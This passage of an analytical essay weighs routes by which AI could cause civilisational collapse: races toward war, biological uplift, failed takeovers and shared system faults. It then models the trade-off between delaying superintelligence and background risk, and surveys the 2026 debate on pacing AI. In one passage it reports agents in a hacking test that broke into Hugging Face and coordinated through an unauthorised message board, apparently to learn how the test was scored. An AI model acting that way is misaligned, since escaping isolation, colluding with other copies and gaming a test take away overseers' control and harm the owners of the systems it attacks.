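Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities and argue that each step towards lasting collapse needs its own evidence. Evidence that AI could start a war, for example, does not show that the war would break industrial society or that the survivors would fail to recover.

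### How an AI race could lead to war

Fear of a surprise attack can make two nuclear powers fight even though neither wants to. An AI race adds what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which the weaker side cannot trust the stronger one to keep a bargain once its lead grows.

Suppose two equal rivals are competing over 100 units of wealth and power, and one of them, the leader, is about to build superintelligence. If the other waits, it expects the leader to leave it only 10 units. If it attacks now, it has an even chance of taking whatever the war does not destroy. A war that destroyed 30 units would leave it with 35 on average, so it would rather fight. Both would be better off if the leader gave the other 40 units to prevent the war. The leader would promise to do so, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it had superintelligence.

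Nuclear weapons normally prevent such wars by making them too destructive. In this example, attacking is worthwhile only if the war destroys fewer than 80 of the 100 units. But if leaders believe that losing the AI race means losing everything, almost any war looks better than waiting. AI could also help a country find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, which would make a first strike look less suicidal.

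A government might attack only its rival's data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that countries would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and that the fear of sabotage could discourage everyone from making one. Iran's drone strikes in 2026 showed that data centres are easy to damage. But this deterrence works only if each side knows how close the other is to dominance, and most of the evidence is inside private companies. A government that overestimated its rival's progress could needlessly bomb a nuclear-armed country.

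History gives some reassurance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, although a few prominent people suggested threatening an attack. Israel did bomb an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Governments seem much more willing to strike early against a weak opponent than a strong one. We can only guess whether that would hold if they expected superintelligence within months.

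### Biological weapons

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that superintelligence would be dangerous even if nobody lost control of it, because it would give people enormous power and make dangerous technologies easier to create. He thinks many people dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. His argument is close to the vulnerable world hypothesis, and the most worrying case is biology.

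The best direct test so far found that AI had little effect on how beginners performed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, tested 153 novices on laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people who could use mid-2025 AI models as well as the internet completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

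So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though chance could explain each difference. A combined estimate put its success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the other group, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that these models did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, but it cannot rule out that they doubled a beginner's chances of success on a typical task.

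Later models are more capable, and their developers' findings are more worrying. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the AI company Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These findings are consistent with the trial, because they concern people who already have money and skills. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and no published trial seems to have tested novices with 2026 models.

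Skilled groups probably add more to the risk of collapse than beginners do. If 1,000 groups had the necessary skills and each had a one in 100,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year, there would be about a 1 percent chance of an attempt each year. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, the yearly risk of a successful attack would be 0.01 percent. If AI raised the success rate to one in 20, that risk would be five times as high, even with the same number of groups. Sotos assumed in the formula that a weapon never fails once used, and AI may make that assumption more accurate.

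### Failed takeovers and systems that fail together

A failed AI takeover could still cause a collapse. The AI systems might attack power grids or set off a nuclear exchange, and people might have to shut down data centres and communications networks to stop them. The more of the economy depended on AI by then, the more harm the shutdown itself would do.

Nothing close to this has happened, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so the episode is weak evidence about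 AI systems seizing power, but much better evidence that hundreds of copies of a model can go wrong together.

Faults shared by many systems could be dangerous even if no AI attacked anyone. For example, ten regional power grids might each run on different software and have a 1 percent chance of a long failure in any year. If the failures are independent, all ten will almost never fail in the same year. Suppose all ten then switch to one AI system that has a 0.1 percent chance each year of a fault that shuts down every grid. Each region's risk falls to a tenth of what it was, but the chance of losing all ten together rises from almost zero to one in 1,000 a year. Every operator had a good reason to switch, so this danger can grow without anyone being careless.

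In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Most services were back within days, largely because technicians could repair the machines by hand. Recovery would take longer if the system that failed had also replaced the technicians. After thirty years of AI control, a power company might have nobody left who had ever restarted a grid, just as the American weapons laboratories had few people left who had made Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads.

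### How AI could protect civilisation

AI could help defend against disease by spotting outbreaks early and designing vaccines, but testing a vaccine usually takes longer than designing it. In January 2020 the drug company Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the release of the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after trials in tens of thousands of people. AI that designed it in an hour would have saved at most a few days. Bostrom (2026) similarly argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even if AI just short of AGI made medical breakthroughs, clinical trials and worldwide distribution would delay their effect on death rates.

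Governments could also use AI to check that others are keeping their agreements. An AI inspector could read a country's secret records, report only whether they showed a breach, and delete everything it had seen. Governments often refuse inspections for fear of revealing other secrets, and such an inspector would reduce that risk. But neither side would trust an inspector that the other had built. Software that counts missiles in satellite images to verify a treaty can also help an enemy target them.

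Robots could reduce the damage after a catastrophe. If a pandemic killed most engineers but left the power on, AI systems able to do the engineers' work could direct robots to run water plants, farms and perhaps chip factories. Robots would be far less useful after a nuclear war, when electricity and spare parts would be scarce. To sustain an economy through decades of disruption, robots would also have to make their own replacements, including the chips, which no robots can yet do.

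Some writers go further and see superintelligence as the way out of the time of perils. Macias (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* that nuclear weapons already make the world so dangerous that developing AI probably lowers existential risk overall. He thinks the worst alignment problem is between human groups, and that AGI could solve it by replacing human political systems.

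The mathematics partly supports the argument, because even a small yearly risk adds up if it never falls. At 0.2 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years is about 86 percent. But this shows only that the risk must fall, and disarmament or better defences against disease could also lower it. If the risk were 0.2 percent a year this century and halved every century afterwards, humanity would have about a two in three chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever. Superintelligence might reduce the risk faster than anything else could, but it is much harder to show that nothing else would work.

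For many years, superintelligence might also fail to protect people. Rival governments could each control one, and none would let another's AI guard its nuclear weapons. Attackers could use an AI-designed pathogen as soon as they had made it, while defenders would still have to manufacture vaccines and persuade people to take them. If a single country controlled the only superintelligence, a war between great powers would be less likely, but that country's leaders could use it to impose a lasting dictatorship.

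### A ban followed by decline

Fear of AI could cause technological regression even without a violent disaster. In a speculative scenario from MacAskill, humanity survives the AI transition after several narrow escapes, and a religious or political movement then wins a complete ban on advanced AI. Birth rates stay low, industries close one after another, and by 2400 the population has fallen to a few hundred million and can no longer make advanced chips. When the population eventually grows again, humanity has to go through the AI transition a second time.

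The population figures are possible. If women had an average of 1.5 children, each generation would be about 71 percent as large as the one before. A population of ten billion in 2100 would fall to about 350 million by 2400, after ten generations. But birth rates would have to stay that low for three centuries, even though families with more children would make up a growing share of the population. And 350 million people, about as many as now live in the United States, could probably still run power stations and fairly advanced factories.

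The ban would also have to hold everywhere. The Ming court could stop building its largest ships because nobody else wanted them, but almost every business and army is a possible customer for AI. A country that broke the ban could gain an enormous advantage. A narrower ban on superintelligence would not have the same effect, because chipmakers would still have phones, cars and ordinary computers to supply. This route to regression therefore seems much less likely than a war or a pandemic.

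### When a delay is worth its cost

If AI brings a new danger but also protects against older ones, people have to decide how long to wait for it. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction that seems to come from Bostrom. A state risk comes from staying in a dangerous condition, so it grows with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and it does not generally grow just because the move takes longer. Nuclear war is mainly a state risk, and losing control of superintelligence is mainly a step risk.

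Suppose the world faces a 0.2 percent chance each year of an existential catastrophe from causes such as war and disease, and that safe superintelligence would end this risk. A two-year delay then carries a 1 − 0.998², or about 0.4 percent, chance of catastrophe during the wait. If two more years of safety work would cut the risk of the AI transition from 10 to 9 percent, the delay is worthwhile, because it raises humanity's chance of getting through both dangers from 90 to about 90.6 percent. The delay breaks even if the work cuts the transition risk to about 9.64 percent. This cut is slightly less than 0.4 percentage points because a catastrophe during the wait makes no difference in cases where the transition would have failed anyway.

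*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a general rule. Let δ be the yearly background risk and r the transition risk, which safety research reduces by a proportion λ each year. Waiting improves humanity's chances until r has fallen to about

δ / (λ + δ)

With δ at 0.1 percent and λ at 10 percent, the threshold is about 1 percent. If the transition risk started at 10 percent, people would do best to wait about 23 years, which would raise their overall chance of success from 90 to 97 percent. If research stopped making progress, λ would be zero and waiting would achieve nothing.

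A government that feared being destroyed would launch much sooner. If it thought this had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, it would launch once the transition risk fell below about 9 percent. A new safety technique could then do harm. If it cut the transition risk from 12 to 7 percent, the government would launch at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait about another twenty years.

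The background figure should include only disasters from which humanity would never recover. Ord's estimates imply about 7 percentage points of such risk over a century from causes other than AI. That is roughly 0.07 percent a year, so a two-year delay would add only about 0.15 points of risk. But the years just before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous. A pause would prolong one of the most dangerous periods if it began after AI had made biological weapons easier to build but before AI had improved the defences against them.

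In a 2026 paper, Bostrom favours much shorter delays because he considers only people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them an average of 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching immediately is better than never launching as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

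Bostrom often finds that a short delay before launching AGI is best. He suggests reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely, because researchers would probably learn most about safety once they had the finished system to study.

His model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, so nearly 5 percent of people would die during a two-year wait. The wait would then have to cut a 10 percent transition risk to about 5.5 percent to be worthwhile. But 170,000 people die each day, which amounts to only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. At that rate, about 1.5 percent of the people now alive would die during the wait, and cutting the risk from 10 to 8.6 percent would justify it.

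Bostrom's paper leaves the question of future generations for later work, and including them would usually favour more caution. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

### The 2026 debate on pacing AI

These trade-offs became a practical question in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He hoped to gain perhaps an extra year or two. At a background risk of 0.2 percent a year, a delay of that length would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of background risk.

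Axios reported in August that OpenAI had already stopped part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and AP reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The same report says METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, work that used to take two years now takes one, and an extra year would only give safety researchers back the time they would have had at the old pace.

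A delay helps only if people use it well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train and test their models and how societies govern them, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from improving its models to alignment and safety, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These are signs of effort, but they do not show how far the transition risk fell.

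Rivals are a bigger difficulty. Amodei says the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. A delay of a year or two by American companies alone could use up that lead. In a hypothetical race, a careful company's superintelligence would carry an 8 percent risk and a careless rival's 12 percent. If a delay cut the careful company's risk to 7 percent but gave the rival a one in four chance of finishing first, the overall risk would rise to 8.25 percent. If both slowed down and each cut its risk by a point, the overall risk would fall.

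Amodei wants American law to make every leading company slow down. One of his proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop the next one. If a company now produces a new generation every four months, the wait could stretch the cycle to six or seven months and reduce the number of generations in two years from six to three or four. The effect would probably be smaller, because older models could still help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself.

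OpenAI's leaders replied within hours. The UA.News article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that they proposed a flexible limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which companies could raise only after proving that their safeguards were good enough for the next level. The leaders did not explain what governments should do or how to punish a company that broke the limit. The article also notes that a private agreement among competitors to slow down might count as an illegal cartel, which is another reason to prefer a law.

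UA.News names Jensen Huang as one opponent of slowing AI development. He heads Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies and would lose orders if they trained fewer models. Other opponents suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its smaller competitors. Neither motive shows whether a delay would make AI safer, and Bostrom gives more substantial reasons why a pause could backfire. Research could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Better chips and algorithms could also accumulate during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast when it ended.

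Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have kept releasing their most advanced models, and that Anthropic launched two in November. Amodei regards a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

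Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligence. A ban would avoid the transition risk as long as it held, but the background risk would remain. At 0.2 percent a year, that risk reaches about 9.5 percent after 50 years, nearly as much as a 10 percent transition risk. Supporters of a ban therefore need to show either that the transition would remain more dangerous than the accumulated background risk, or that governments could make war and engineered disease much less likely without superintelligence.
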